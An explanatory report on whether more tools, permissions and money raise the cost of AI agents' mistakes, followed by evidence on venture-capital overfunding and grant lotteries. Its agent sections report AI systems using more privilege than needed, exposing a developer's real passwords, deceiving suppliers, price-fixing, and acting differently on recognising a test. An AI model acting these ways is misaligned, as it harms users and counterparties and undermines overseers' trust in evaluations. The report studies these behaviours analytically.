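Flint and colleagues' experiment shows that testing one agent, or a small group, can give the wrong idea of what a larger group will do. A single agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Neither word is a mistake, so the experiment doesn't measure an error rate. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between group and individual preferences, not a conflict with human values.

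## Do more tools, permissions and money make mistakes costlier?

More compute mainly changes how often an agent fails, while tools, permissions and money also change how much damage a failure can do. Having more tools gives the agent more chances to pick the wrong one, which affects its error rate, and having more powerful tools, such as ones that can delete files or move money, makes each mistake more severe.

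### Longer lists of tools

Owners usually add tools in bundles. An MCP server is a small program that connects agents to something outside the model, such as a calendar or a database, using the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for such connections. The 177,436 tools in Stein's survey came from 19,388 of these servers, an average of about nine each, so an owner who connects an agent to ten servers adds roughly 90 tools.

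Suppose that whenever an agent chooses a tool, it has a 0.1% chance of picking each tool it doesn't need. With 10 tools, it chooses wrongly 0.9% of the time, and with 100 tools, 9.4%. If every wrong choice does the same damage, the ratio of loss to output rises more than elevenfold.

Real tool lists are less uniform than this. An agent issuing a refund might confuse two refund tools, but it is unlikely to pick a weather tool, so the number of similar tools probably matters more than the total. If the tools only read data and the agent notices its mistake, a wrong choice does little harm beyond wasting some tokens. Extra tools can also prevent errors by giving the agent information it would otherwise lack.

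### More tools that act

Stein counted about 4,900 public tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Tools that take actions make up only 36% of those published, but they account for most downloads because a few are very popular.

Many of the popular tools are general-purpose ones, which let an agent control a web browser or run any code it writes. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the 16 months of the survey, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that act. It is fairly easy to work out the worst an agent could do with a tool that only sends cryptocurrency, but much harder with a browser, which the agent could use to shop, delete an account or download malware.

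Servers with payment tools increased 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, from 47 to 1,578, while the total number of tools grew about as fast, at 36-fold. Stein found far more tools for high-stakes financial jobs than the stakes of those jobs would predict. But most tools that take actions support medium-stakes work such as computer administration. In medicine, for instance, tools help process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Looking only at public tools may understate the stakes, because companies can build more powerful ones for private use.

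### Agents that use more power than they need

When several tools can do a job, an agent's choice of tool affects how much damage it risks. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three tools with limited permissions and three with wider ones, and any of the six could do the job. To answer a question about someone's calendar, for example, a limited tool might read only the calendar, while a wider one could also open emails and files. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that the limited tools were sufficient.

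Yang and colleagues made weaker tools fail temporarily, for instance with a connection error. The agent then had up to five turns to try again, switch to another weaker tool or use a more powerful one. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying every suitable weaker one.

The table combines their results across five types of risk and also shows two of them separately. Authority escalation means using administrator-level powers, and scope expansion means affecting more users or systems than the task requires.

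| Model | All tasks | Authority escalation | Scope expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
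| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

The two small open models at the top did worst, but size doesn't fully explain the results, since the much larger Qwen3.5-397B used excessive power on a third of the tasks. Rates ranged from 2.6% to 64.9%, so the choice of model matters a lot, though every model tested now has stronger competitors.

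Failures made agents much more likely to turn to powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 of the 544 tasks (0.9%), but did so after trying one weaker tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. Excluding tasks where it had already used a powerful tool, these are at least 2.4% and 6.7%. It was therefore about seven times as likely to overreach after trying two weaker tools as it was at the start. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in several other models.

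Using a powerful tool raises the cost of any error the agent then makes, though using it isn't itself an error if the task gets done. Suppose a mistake with a narrow tool costs $20 and one with a powerful tool costs $2,000. If an agent uses the powerful tool 1% of the time, its average mistake costs about $40. At 7%, the average is about $159, even though the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

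A larger compute budget can therefore indirectly make errors more severe. An agent that can keep trying for longer will have more tool calls fail, and each failure may push it towards a more powerful tool. Yang and colleagues tested only five turns, so they can't show whether this tendency keeps rising in long runs. Instructions in the prompt had only a limited effect once tools began to fail. Training models to prefer the weaker tools worked much better, without much loss of general ability.

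### What coding agents have broken

Yang and colleagues' agents worked in a simulation, where they couldn't harm anyone. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied real damage. They used three AI models to narrow 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 coding models down to 789, then had people read those. They confirmed 547 incidents in which ordinary use, not an attack, had led to harm.

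The annotators rated each incident's severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical). They rated 150 incidents critical and another 176 high, together 60% of the total. Systems stopped working properly in 411 incidents, 170 involved lost data and 101 involved a security breach. An incident could have several of these effects. In one incident, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session and replaced them with 555 lines that didn't work.

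Al Hasan and Biswas rated 65% of the incidents in bug fixing and 68% of those in setup and configuration as high or critical severity, but rated over half of those in optimisation and documentation lower. They conclude that severe failures are associated with write access, meaning permission to change files and systems.

This is plausible, but they compare kinds of task, not levels of permission. They describe optimisation and documentation as read-only, yet optimising a program means changing its code, and agents usually save documentation to a file. The comparison group is also small, with 18 optimisation incidents and 46 documentation incidents. Isolating the effect of write access would require giving the same agent the same tasks with and without it.

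Like Khan's collection of budget overruns, this set of incidents excludes tasks that went well, so it can't show how often agents fail, as Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the incidents, but they may also account for a large share of all the work agents do. The number of failure labels they assigned rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, which could be because agents got worse or because more people used them. Users are also more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy comment, so 60% probably overstates the share of all failures that are severe.

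Individual incidents still show how permissions turn a small mistake into an expensive one. One developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a development project with 35 megabytes of data. The agent chose a large commercial database costing $375 a month, and the developer noticed only when a $2,400 bill arrived six months later for work that should have cost about $30. The database worked, so the agent would have passed a test of whether it had completed the task.

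That was one of 48 incidents that caused a financial loss. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute these losses mainly to agents buying more computing capacity than they needed, but they put only two incidents in that category. Most of the losses must therefore have had other causes, so they are weak evidence that agents with access to money tend to overspend.

Another incident resembles the overreach in Yang and colleagues' simulation. A developer asked an agent to investigate an authorisation error. Instead of requesting a test password, the agent searched the developer's computer for real ones and used them in a command that exposed them in an outside company's logs. The agent had permission to read the file containing the passwords, but nobody had intended it to use them this way.

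### An agent that runs a shop

An agent's mistakes are easier to measure in money when it runs a business. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, had an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment.

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, message customers and send emails to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. The published instructions leave the starting balance blank.

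The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of the metal tungsten, and others soon wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, then bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in its net worth. It also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and let them talk it into discounts and free goods. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced a plan to end discounts but brought them back within days.

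Some mistakes reduce output instead of causing a direct loss. A customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It passed up about $85, which doesn't appear as a loss in its account.

Anthropic changed much of the set-up for a second phase, described in a December report also titled *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to 4.5. It could see what each item had cost, track customers and orders, browse supplier websites, set reminders and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself and had to check with a person before each purchase.

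The business gradually began to make money and expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes to be a simple requirement that Claudius check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

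Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which gave up the full price of an item instead of part of it. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic noticed that it had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing, did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job.

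We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and customers also grew tired of asking for discounts. But some changes closely match particular mistakes. For example, an agent that can see what it paid for a cube is less likely to sell it at a loss, whichever model it uses. The agent's habit of giving in to customers lasted longer, though better instructions reduced it.

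Most of the remaining mistakes in the second phase were about what Claudius had the authority to do. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The onions were worth about $260, but that is a poor guide to the possible legal cost. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and people stepped in again.

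Hostile customers could still ruin the business. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the set-up in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent running the kiosk received $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, which was disastrous for its finances. This agent also had another agent as its boss. The profits in Anthropic's own offices therefore depended partly on customers mostly acting in good faith.

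### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs also runs a simulated shop, *Vending-Bench 2*, which makes models easier to compare because the task stays the same. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, says that the agent pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days. The agent finds products through web searches, bargains with suppliers by email, and plans with notes and reminders, but it can't reverse a payment.

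The second version is deliberately harder than the first. Some suppliers charge unreasonable prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. These were the top five models on the leaderboard in September 2026, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Final balance | Spread between runs | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | 31 |
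| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | 19 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 | 18 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead is large compared with the spread, but Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are effectively tied. All five made a healthy profit, but even the best earned only about a quarter of what a good human strategy might. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that such a strategy would bring in about $63,000 a year, a figure that was calculated rather than measured from a person playing the game.

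Newer models usually earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, 16% more than Grok 4.6. But Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, 17% less than Opus 5.

A capable model may earn less because it recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a run by Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth. The model recalled details from a paper about the benchmark and treated a supplier's collapse and customers' complaints as parts of an exam. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. A low score under these conditions may be a poor guide to how the model would run a real shop,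 where it might behave less cautiously.

The final balance also leaves out harm to other people. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms a supplier had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These harms would count as losses in the loss-to-output ratio, but they can raise a Vending-Bench score. An owner who increased an agent's budget because of its balance might be rewarding cheating.

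Better behaviour may therefore lower the score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier Claude models but behaved better, although it still joined other agents in fixing prices, less often than its predecessors. One model's results aren't enough to show that honesty reduces earnings, and Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers yet earned less than Opus 5.

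Real markets have been less profitable so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and try to make money from real customers. By early December 2026, eight of the businesses on its website, including one that sold printed funeral programmes, had made a total of 11 sales and lost between $18 and $503 each. New businesses often lose money at first, so these losses don't yet show whether the ideas were bad, but they do show that a $15,000 profit in a simulation doesn't guarantee a profit with real customers.

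### The same agent with more money

Vending-Bench 2 gives every model the same $500, so it compares models rather than amounts of capital. Project Vend changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of a larger balance. Neither experiment therefore shows whether an agent's losses would grow faster than its output if its owner gave it more money and changed nothing else.

The answer probably depends on how much money the business can use. Suppose an agent earns $100 a week from its stock and wastes 2% of its balance each week on bad purchases. With a balance of $500, it wastes $10 a week, so its ratio of loss to output is 0.1. If the owner raises the balance to $5,000 but the agent can sell no more than before, it wastes $100 a week and the ratio rises to 1, even though the agent is no less competent.

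Project Vend's instructions suggest that a small shop could reach this point quickly. The machine held about 10 products per slot, and the storeroom held about 30 of each product. Once both were full, more money would not have increased snack sales, but it could have funded more bad purchases like the tungsten cubes.

The ratio would stay at 0.1 if the extra money also raised weekly earnings tenfold, for example by paying for more machines. It could fall if the money let the agent buy at wholesale prices. But Claude Fable 5.2 missed those prices because it ordered cautiously, and a larger balance doesn't help an agent that leaves the extra money unspent.

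The example also assumes that waste grows in proportion to the balance, which is uncertain. A direct test would be to give copies of one agent $500, $5,000 and $50,000 in the same market and record how much each copy earned and wasted.

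## Do startups that raise more venture capital do worse?

Investors have long given startups very different amounts of money without being sure how well each could use it. Many believe that too much money ruins a young company. If they are right, a startup's waste grows faster than its useful output as its funding rises, and an AI agent's owner would want to avoid the same pattern.

Venture capital is money that specialised firms invest in young companies in exchange for a share of the ownership (equity). Most of it comes from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, which commit it to a fund with a ten-year life (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021, *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*). The venture firm invests in a number of startups, usually over several rounds each. It makes money when another company buys a startup or when the startup holds an initial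 public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

Most of the profit in venture capital comes from a few large winners. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites estimates that about half of venture-backed startups end up worth nothing to their investors, and that 10% of investments bring in 85% of the returns. The venture firm Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and its stake was worth $4 billion when it sold in 2005, enough to cover the total loss of more than 300 other investments of the same size. So a high failure rate alone doesn't show that investors chose badly or gave startups too much money.

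### How too much money could hurt

Overfunding means giving a company more capital than it can use well at its stage. A startup with plenty of cash can hire salespeople and add features before it knows whether anyone wants the product. If nobody does, it may have to pay a large staff while it looks for a better idea.

Managers may also spend spare cash on themselves or on poor projects. Gompers and Lerner (2003), in *Short-Term America Revisited*, recall a 1976 argument by the economists Jensen and Meckling that a manager who owns only part of a company fully enjoys a lavish office but bears only part of its cost. In 1986, Jensen added that managers with more cash than their good projects need tend to put it into bad projects instead of returning it to shareholders. Jensen had mature, profitable companies in mind. Most startups have no profits to waste, so the argument applies to them only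 when investors provide more money than the startups need.

Extra money can also let a startup pursue a bad idea for longer. Venture firms usually release money in stages, so managers have to show results to get more. But Gompers and Lerner note that when a venture firm's funds grow quickly, it often invests more in each company up front, because its partners have no time to supervise more companies. Larger upfront investments weaken the firm's control over each company.

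But more money also gives a startup time to fix its product and a reserve in case investors later lose interest. It may also help a startup win a market that has room for only one company. In the theoretical model in Norback, Persson and Tag's *Risky Business* (2025), fast growth offers higher returns than slow growth but carries more risk. A startup that grows fast and fails therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

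### Two popular comparisons

Founder Collective's *Overdosing on VC* compares 71 technology companies that went public between 2011 and 2015. Founder Collective is a venture firm that encourages founders to raise less money, so it had an interest in showing that less-funded companies do better. The median company among the 20 that had raised the most had raised $193 million and was worth $2.1 billion, compared with $37 million and $1.7 billion among the 20 that had raised the least. Shares in the least-funded group had risen 89% since their IPOs, compared with 22% for the most-funded group.

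Even at face value, these figures show steeply diminishing but positive returns to extra funding, not that the money destroyed value. The median company in the better-funded group had raised about five times as much ($156 million more) and was worth 24% more ($400 million more), an elasticity of about 0.13. Founder Collective also left Facebook out of most of its comparisons, which makes sense for describing typical companies but omits the kind of exceptional company that venture capital depends on. Facebook was worth about $364 billion, and the other 70 companies were worth $202 billion combined.

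A more serious problem is that the sample contains only companies that went public. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 startups receive a little money and 1,000 receive a lot. Half of the startups in each group have a strong product and would each be worth $3 billion at an IPO, while the rest would each be worth $1 billion.

| | A little money | A lot of money |
|---|---|---|
| Strong startups that go public | 50 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
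| Weak startups that go public | 5 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Average value of those that go public | $2.8 billion | $2.3 billion |

More money improved the chances of both kinds of startup, yet the well-funded companies that went public look worse on average. Almost none of the weak startups reached an IPO without much money, so the comparison is between mostly strong startups that raised little and a mix of strong and weak ones that raised a lot. This selection effect could produce Founder Collective's result even if extra money always helped.

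Share price growth after the IPO has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the starting price. Founder Collective acknowledges that private investors may have captured the heavily funded companies' gains before the public could buy shares.

Another popular claim is that 74% of fast-growing internet startups fail because of premature scaling, which means expanding before the business is ready. It comes from the *Startup Genome Report Extra on Premature Scaling* (Marmer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2011), which used data on more than 3,200 startups. In *How to Scale a Startup*, the venture firm CRV still calls premature scaling the "single most validated cause of startup death in the research".

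The definition of premature scaling makes much of the evidence circular. Gauthier (2011) explains in *Premature Scaling* that the project gave each startup an "actual" stage, based on customer response such as users and revenue, and a "behavioural" stage, based on things the startup controls, such as hiring and fundraising. It counted a startup as premature if its behavioural stage was ahead of its actual stage. If two startups each hire 40 people, and one then attracts a million users while the other attracts none, only the second counts as having scaled too early.

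Marmer and colleagues also report that no startup that scaled prematurely passed 100,000 users, and that 93% of these startups never earned more than $100,000 a month. But they define premature scaling by users and revenue, so such results are likely whatever effect early hiring has. Their finding that these startups had raised about three times as much money before scaling has the same problem, because raising a lot early is one of their signs of premature scaling.

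The 74% is also less striking because Marmer and colleagues found that 70% of all the startups had scaled prematurely. If 74% is the share of failed startups that had scaled prematurely, and 90% of startups fail, as they say, then about 95% of the startups that scaled prematurely failed, compared with 78% of the others. The 74% can't be the share of all startups that failed because they scaled prematurely, since only 70% did so.

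### Hiring early

Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale*, treated a startup's first job advertisement for a manager or salesperson as the moment it began to scale. This measure doesn't depend on whether the startup succeeded. Their data covered 6.3 million advertisements from more than 38,000 startups founded in the United States after 2010.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Lee and Kim's business school, the average startup began scaling after four years. Those that began within 6 to 12 months of founding were 20–40% more likely to fail. If 20% of comparable startups failed, for example, 24–28% of early scalers would. Lee and Kim found no evidence that early scalers made up for this with more IPOs or acquisitions.

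Early scalers were also much less likely to run A/B tests, in which a company shows customers two versions of something and compares the results. This fits the theory that early hiring commits a company to a plan it hasn't tested. But founders chose when to hire, and a founder with poor judgement might both hire too soon and fail for other reasons. The study also measured hiring, not funding, so it supports one step of the overfunding argument but doesn't show whether extra money causes early hiring.

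The amount of venture capital a startup raises may have little effect on hiring in its first rounds. Eunson (2002) describes research at Stanford and Washington University that used payroll data from 606 organisations between 1994 and 2000. In early rounds, receiving venture capital at all mattered more for a startup's growth than the amount it received. In later rounds, the amount had a significant effect. So the idea that extra cash leads to overhiring fits later rounds better than early ones, although we can't tell from staff growth whether the new employees were useful.

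### Riskier startups or worse ones?

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied what happens to startups when venture capital is abundant. They took 12,285 US startups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and followed them to the end of 2010. They compared quarters in which investors funded many new startups with quarters in which they funded fewer.

| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
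|---|---|---|
| New startups per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first round | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding, for those that went public | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Startups funded in busy quarters for venture investment failed almost twice as often as those funded in quieter ones. Investors with too much money may have backed worse companies, which is the usual explanation, or they may have backed riskier ones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf distinguished the two by looking at the startups that succeeded, whose successes would be smaller if investors had chosen worse companies and larger if they had chosen riskier ones.

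In the data, the startups that succeeded were more valuable. They also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often, so they seem to have been more inventive too.

Companies that go public at a good time get higher prices, so the stock market could explain some of the difference in value. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore compared companies that went public in the same year, and allowed for differences between industries. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) still raised the value at IPO by $54 million, about 17% of the average. The same move raised the chance of failure from 20% to 35%.

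The evidence that startups funded in busy quarters have more varied outcomes is stronger than the evidence that they do better on average. In the raw figures, IPOs produced about $38 million of value per startup funded in busy quarters and $26 million per startup funded in quiet ones. But if the true gain in value per IPO is only 17%, it is too small to offset the lower share of startups going public, which was 10% in busy quarters and 13% in quiet ones. This calculation is rough because it leaves out acquisitions and combines adjusted figures with unadjusted ones.

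Losses grew faster than output even in the raw figures. If each failed startup lost an average first round of funding, losses were about 3% of IPO value in quiet quarters and 5% in busy ones. These percentages are small because a few successes were worth so much, and they exclude money from later rounds. An investor could reasonably accept the higher loss ratio in exchange for the larger gain.

Booms also attract inexperienced investors, but their arrival doesn't seem to explain most of the extra failures. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's choices in busy quarters with the same investor's choices in quiet ones, the increase in failures was about as large as it was across all investors, and much of the increase in value remained. But the larger successes came mainly from experienced investors, those who had made at least five investments in the previous two years. Less experienced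 investors had more failures in busy quarters without reliably larger successes, which looks more like worse choices than riskier ones.

Alternatively, risky new technologies may attract money, and the money itself may change nothing. To separate the two explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, largely with borrowed money, so the prospects of new startups shouldn't affect how much they raise. But pension funds and endowments often set a single allocation for buyout and venture funds, so when buyout funds raise more, venture funds tend to as well.

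When the researchers used only this part of the variation in venture funding, the effects on both failure and value became larger. This is good evidence that abundant money changes which startups investors choose, provided that buyout fundraising doesn't itself predict riskier startups two years later. It might if, for instance, a long period of cheap credit encouraged both buyout fundraising and riskier startups.

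The dot-com bubble accounts for some of the result. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf left out startups first funded between 1998 and 2000, the effect on failure fell by more than half, while the effect on value hardly changed. In a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2011), they write that booms probably do fund bad companies, and that riskier, more innovative startups get money at the same time.

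None of this shows that money harmed the companies that received it, because a startup funded in a busy quarter didn't necessarily get more money itself. With market conditions and other factors held constant, a startup whose first round was twice as large was about 1.8 percentage points less likely to fail. Investors presumably give more to the startups they think are strongest, so this doesn't prove that the money helped, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if too much funding made startups fail.

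Some startups funded during booms may fail because they can't raise more money later. Janeway and colleagues cite a study of venture firms that had invested heavily in information technology before the dot-com crash. Those firms were more likely than others to stop funding their companies in unrelated fields, such as biotechnology. Parry, an economist who models how startups raise successive rounds, argues that such funding difficulties can force viable companies to close. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, a company like this would count as a failure from a busy quarter, even though it failed because it couldn't raise enough money when it needed it.

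### Higher prices and duplicate companies

Part of the money that enters venture capital in a boom only raises startup valuations. In *Money chasing deals*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) studied more than 4,000 startups between 1987 and 1995. They found that when investors committed twice as much to venture funds, the valuations of the startups those funds backed rose by 7–20%. The higher valuations did not appear related to how well the companies eventually did.

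When investors pay more for a stake in a startup, their returns can fall even if the company does equally well. Suppose a startup worth $15 million raises $5 million. The investor gets a quarter of a company now worth $20 million, and if someone later buys it for $100 million, that share brings in $25 million. If a boom raises the startup's initial value by 20%, to $18 million, the same $5 million buys about 22%, which brings in just under $22 million from the same sale. Poor returns after a boom are therefore weak evidence that startups wasted the money they raised.

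During booms, investors can also fund too many companies with the same idea. In *Short-Term America Revisited*, Gompers and Lerner describe 19 disk-drive makers that received venture capital in the early 1980s, and nine internet pet-food suppliers that competed in the late 1990s. The average publicly traded disk-drive company lost 68% of its value between October 1983 and December 1984. Many such companies duplicated each other's research and bid for the same staff, so even a competent company may have added little. Similarly, when Anthropic's agents were left to choose a project, they often chose the same ones.

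Gompers and Lerner estimated how much this crowding weakened venture capital's effect on patenting, using data from 20 manufacturing industries between 1965 and 1992. In the 1% of cases where an industry received the most exceptional amounts of venture capital in a given year, each dollar increased patenting by about 15% less than it normally did. If an industry received twice as much money at this lower rate, venture capital would still account for 70% more patents, so output would grow more slowly than funding but would not fall. The data end before the boom of 1998–2000, when the effect may have been larger.

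### Larger funds

The amount of money a venture firm manages might also affect how well it invests. *Private Equity Performance* (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005) studied 746 funds, 577 of them venture funds and the rest buyout funds. It scored each fund by comparing the value the fund returned with what its investors would have earned by putting the same money into the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A score of 1 means the two did equally well.

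Larger funds scored higher on average, though performance declined among the very largest. But when the same firm raised a fund twice the size, that fund scored about 0.10 lower, compared with an average score of 0.96. Comparing different firms makes size look helpful because better firms attract more money. The estimate for venture funds alone was the same but less certain.

Luck could explain some of this drop. A firm that gets lucky with one fund can raise more for the next, which will probably do less well whatever its size. *Does Fund Size Affect Private Equity Performance* (Bhardwaj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using donations to universities. A university that receives a large gift tends to invest more with fund managers it already uses, so those managers get extra money for reasons unrelated to their recent results. A fund 1% larger earned about 0.1 percentage points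 less per year, after fees. Larger funds made larger deals, and those deals did worse.

This is some of the best evidence that extra money worsens the recipient's results. But it covers private equity managers, who choose companies, rather than startups, which build products. Private equity also includes buyouts, so the effect on venture funds alone could differ.

Simpler comparisons of venture funds give conflicting results. Axios' *Smaller venture funds continue to outperform the largest ones* (2023) reports an analysis by the venture firm Santé Ventures, which found that funds below $350 million were 50% more likely than funds above $750 million to return 2.5 times their investors' money. Institutional Investor's *Big VC funds are underperforming smaller ones and their future is dim* notes that Santé is a small firm with an interest in the answer, although it used public data. But an analysis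 in Fortune's *Does VC fund size matter* (2012) compared funds from the same year and found that the largest quarter did best, while the smallest funds did significantly worse than larger ones.

The fund administrator Carta reports in *Fresh Data for Emerging VC Managers From 2079 US Funds* that the best tenth of funds that started in 2018 with $1 million to $10 million were worth at least 4.03 times what investors had paid in. For funds with $100 million or more, the figure was 1.67 times. This doesn't show that the typical small fund did better. A small fund usually holds fewer companies, so one very successful company can multiply its value, while a fund without one does badly. Small funds would therefore dominate the top tenth even if fund size had no effect on the average.

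More money also doesn't always widen the spread of results. The asset manager Hamilton Lane's *2025 Market Overview* (2025) shows a narrower spread among larger buyout funds, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that extra money did not change a fund's risk. These findings are compatible with Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's finding that investors choose riskier startups when money is abundant across the market, because a single fund that gets more money can spread it over more investments or put it into larger deals, and neither has to increase the fund's risk.

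### The 2021 boom and the large AI rounds

It is too early to judge startups first funded in the 2021 boom in the same way. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed every startup for at least six years, and successful investments usually take seven to ten years to pay out. Startups that raised very large rounds for AI in 2025 and 2026 have had even less time to use the money.

Carta's figures show that the median annual return for funds that started in 2017 fell from 16.8% at the end of 2021 to 12.0% at the end of 2024. Half of the funds that started in 2018 had still not paid anything back. These funds began investing before the boom, and much of their reported return still rests on estimates of what unsold companies are worth, so the decline could reflect lower prices as much as waste inside the companies.

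Large rounds may also affect startups that don't receive them. Janeway and colleagues describe research on the growth since 2014 in private funding rounds that value a startup at more than $1 billion. In industries that received more of this late-stage money, the number of startups getting early funding fell. The proposed explanation is that a few investors control the late-stage money and prefer larger rounds to more rounds, so early investors favor the startups most likely to attract a large round. Under these conditions, abundant capital could reduce the variety of ideas that investors try, the reverse of what Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found in earlier booms.

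## What happens when extra money is assigned by chance?

Investors give the most money to the startups they think are strongest, so comparing well-funded startups with poorly funded ones can't separate the effect of the money from the quality of the company. When a lottery decides who gets a grant, winners and losers start out alike on average, even in ways nobody can measure, such as talent. If the winners later outperform the losers by more than chance would explain, the grant must be the reason.

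When a lottery isn't possible, researchers can compare applicants just above a funding cut-off with those just below it. Suppose judges score applicants out of 100 and fund everyone above 70. An applicant who scored 71 is hardly different from one who scored 69, whereas comparing all the winners with all the losers would mostly compare good plans with bad ones. This method measures the effect of money only for applicants near the cut-off, and it fails if applicants or judges can nudge a score over it.

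### Small grants and large ones

De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2008), in *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises*, studied 408 tiny businesses in Sri Lanka, such as grocery shops and lace makers. None had paid employees, and each had less than about $1,000 of capital apart from land and buildings. A lottery gave just over half of them a grant of about $100 or $200, in cash or as equipment that the owner chose. These amounts were roughly 55% and 110% of what the typical business had invested. The researchers surveyed the owners every quarter for two years and found that each extra $100 of capital raised monthly profits by about $5. That is a return of about 5% a month, far higher than market interest rates.

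That 5% is the marginal return to capital, the extra profit from one more unit of money. A shop that earns $40 a month on $200 of stock has an average return of 20%, but if another $100 of stock adds only $5 a month, its marginal return is 5%.

The smaller grant raised monthly profits by 760 rupees, or 7.6% of the 10,000 rupees granted. The larger one raised them by about 900 rupees, or 4.5% of 20,000. The second 10,000 rupees added only about 140 rupees a month, a return of 1.4%. These estimates are noisy. The small grant appeared to raise profits by 1,421 rupees when owners received cash and by only 186 when they received equipment. Despite the steep apparent decline in returns, de Mel and colleagues could not rule out that doubling the grant doubled the gain.

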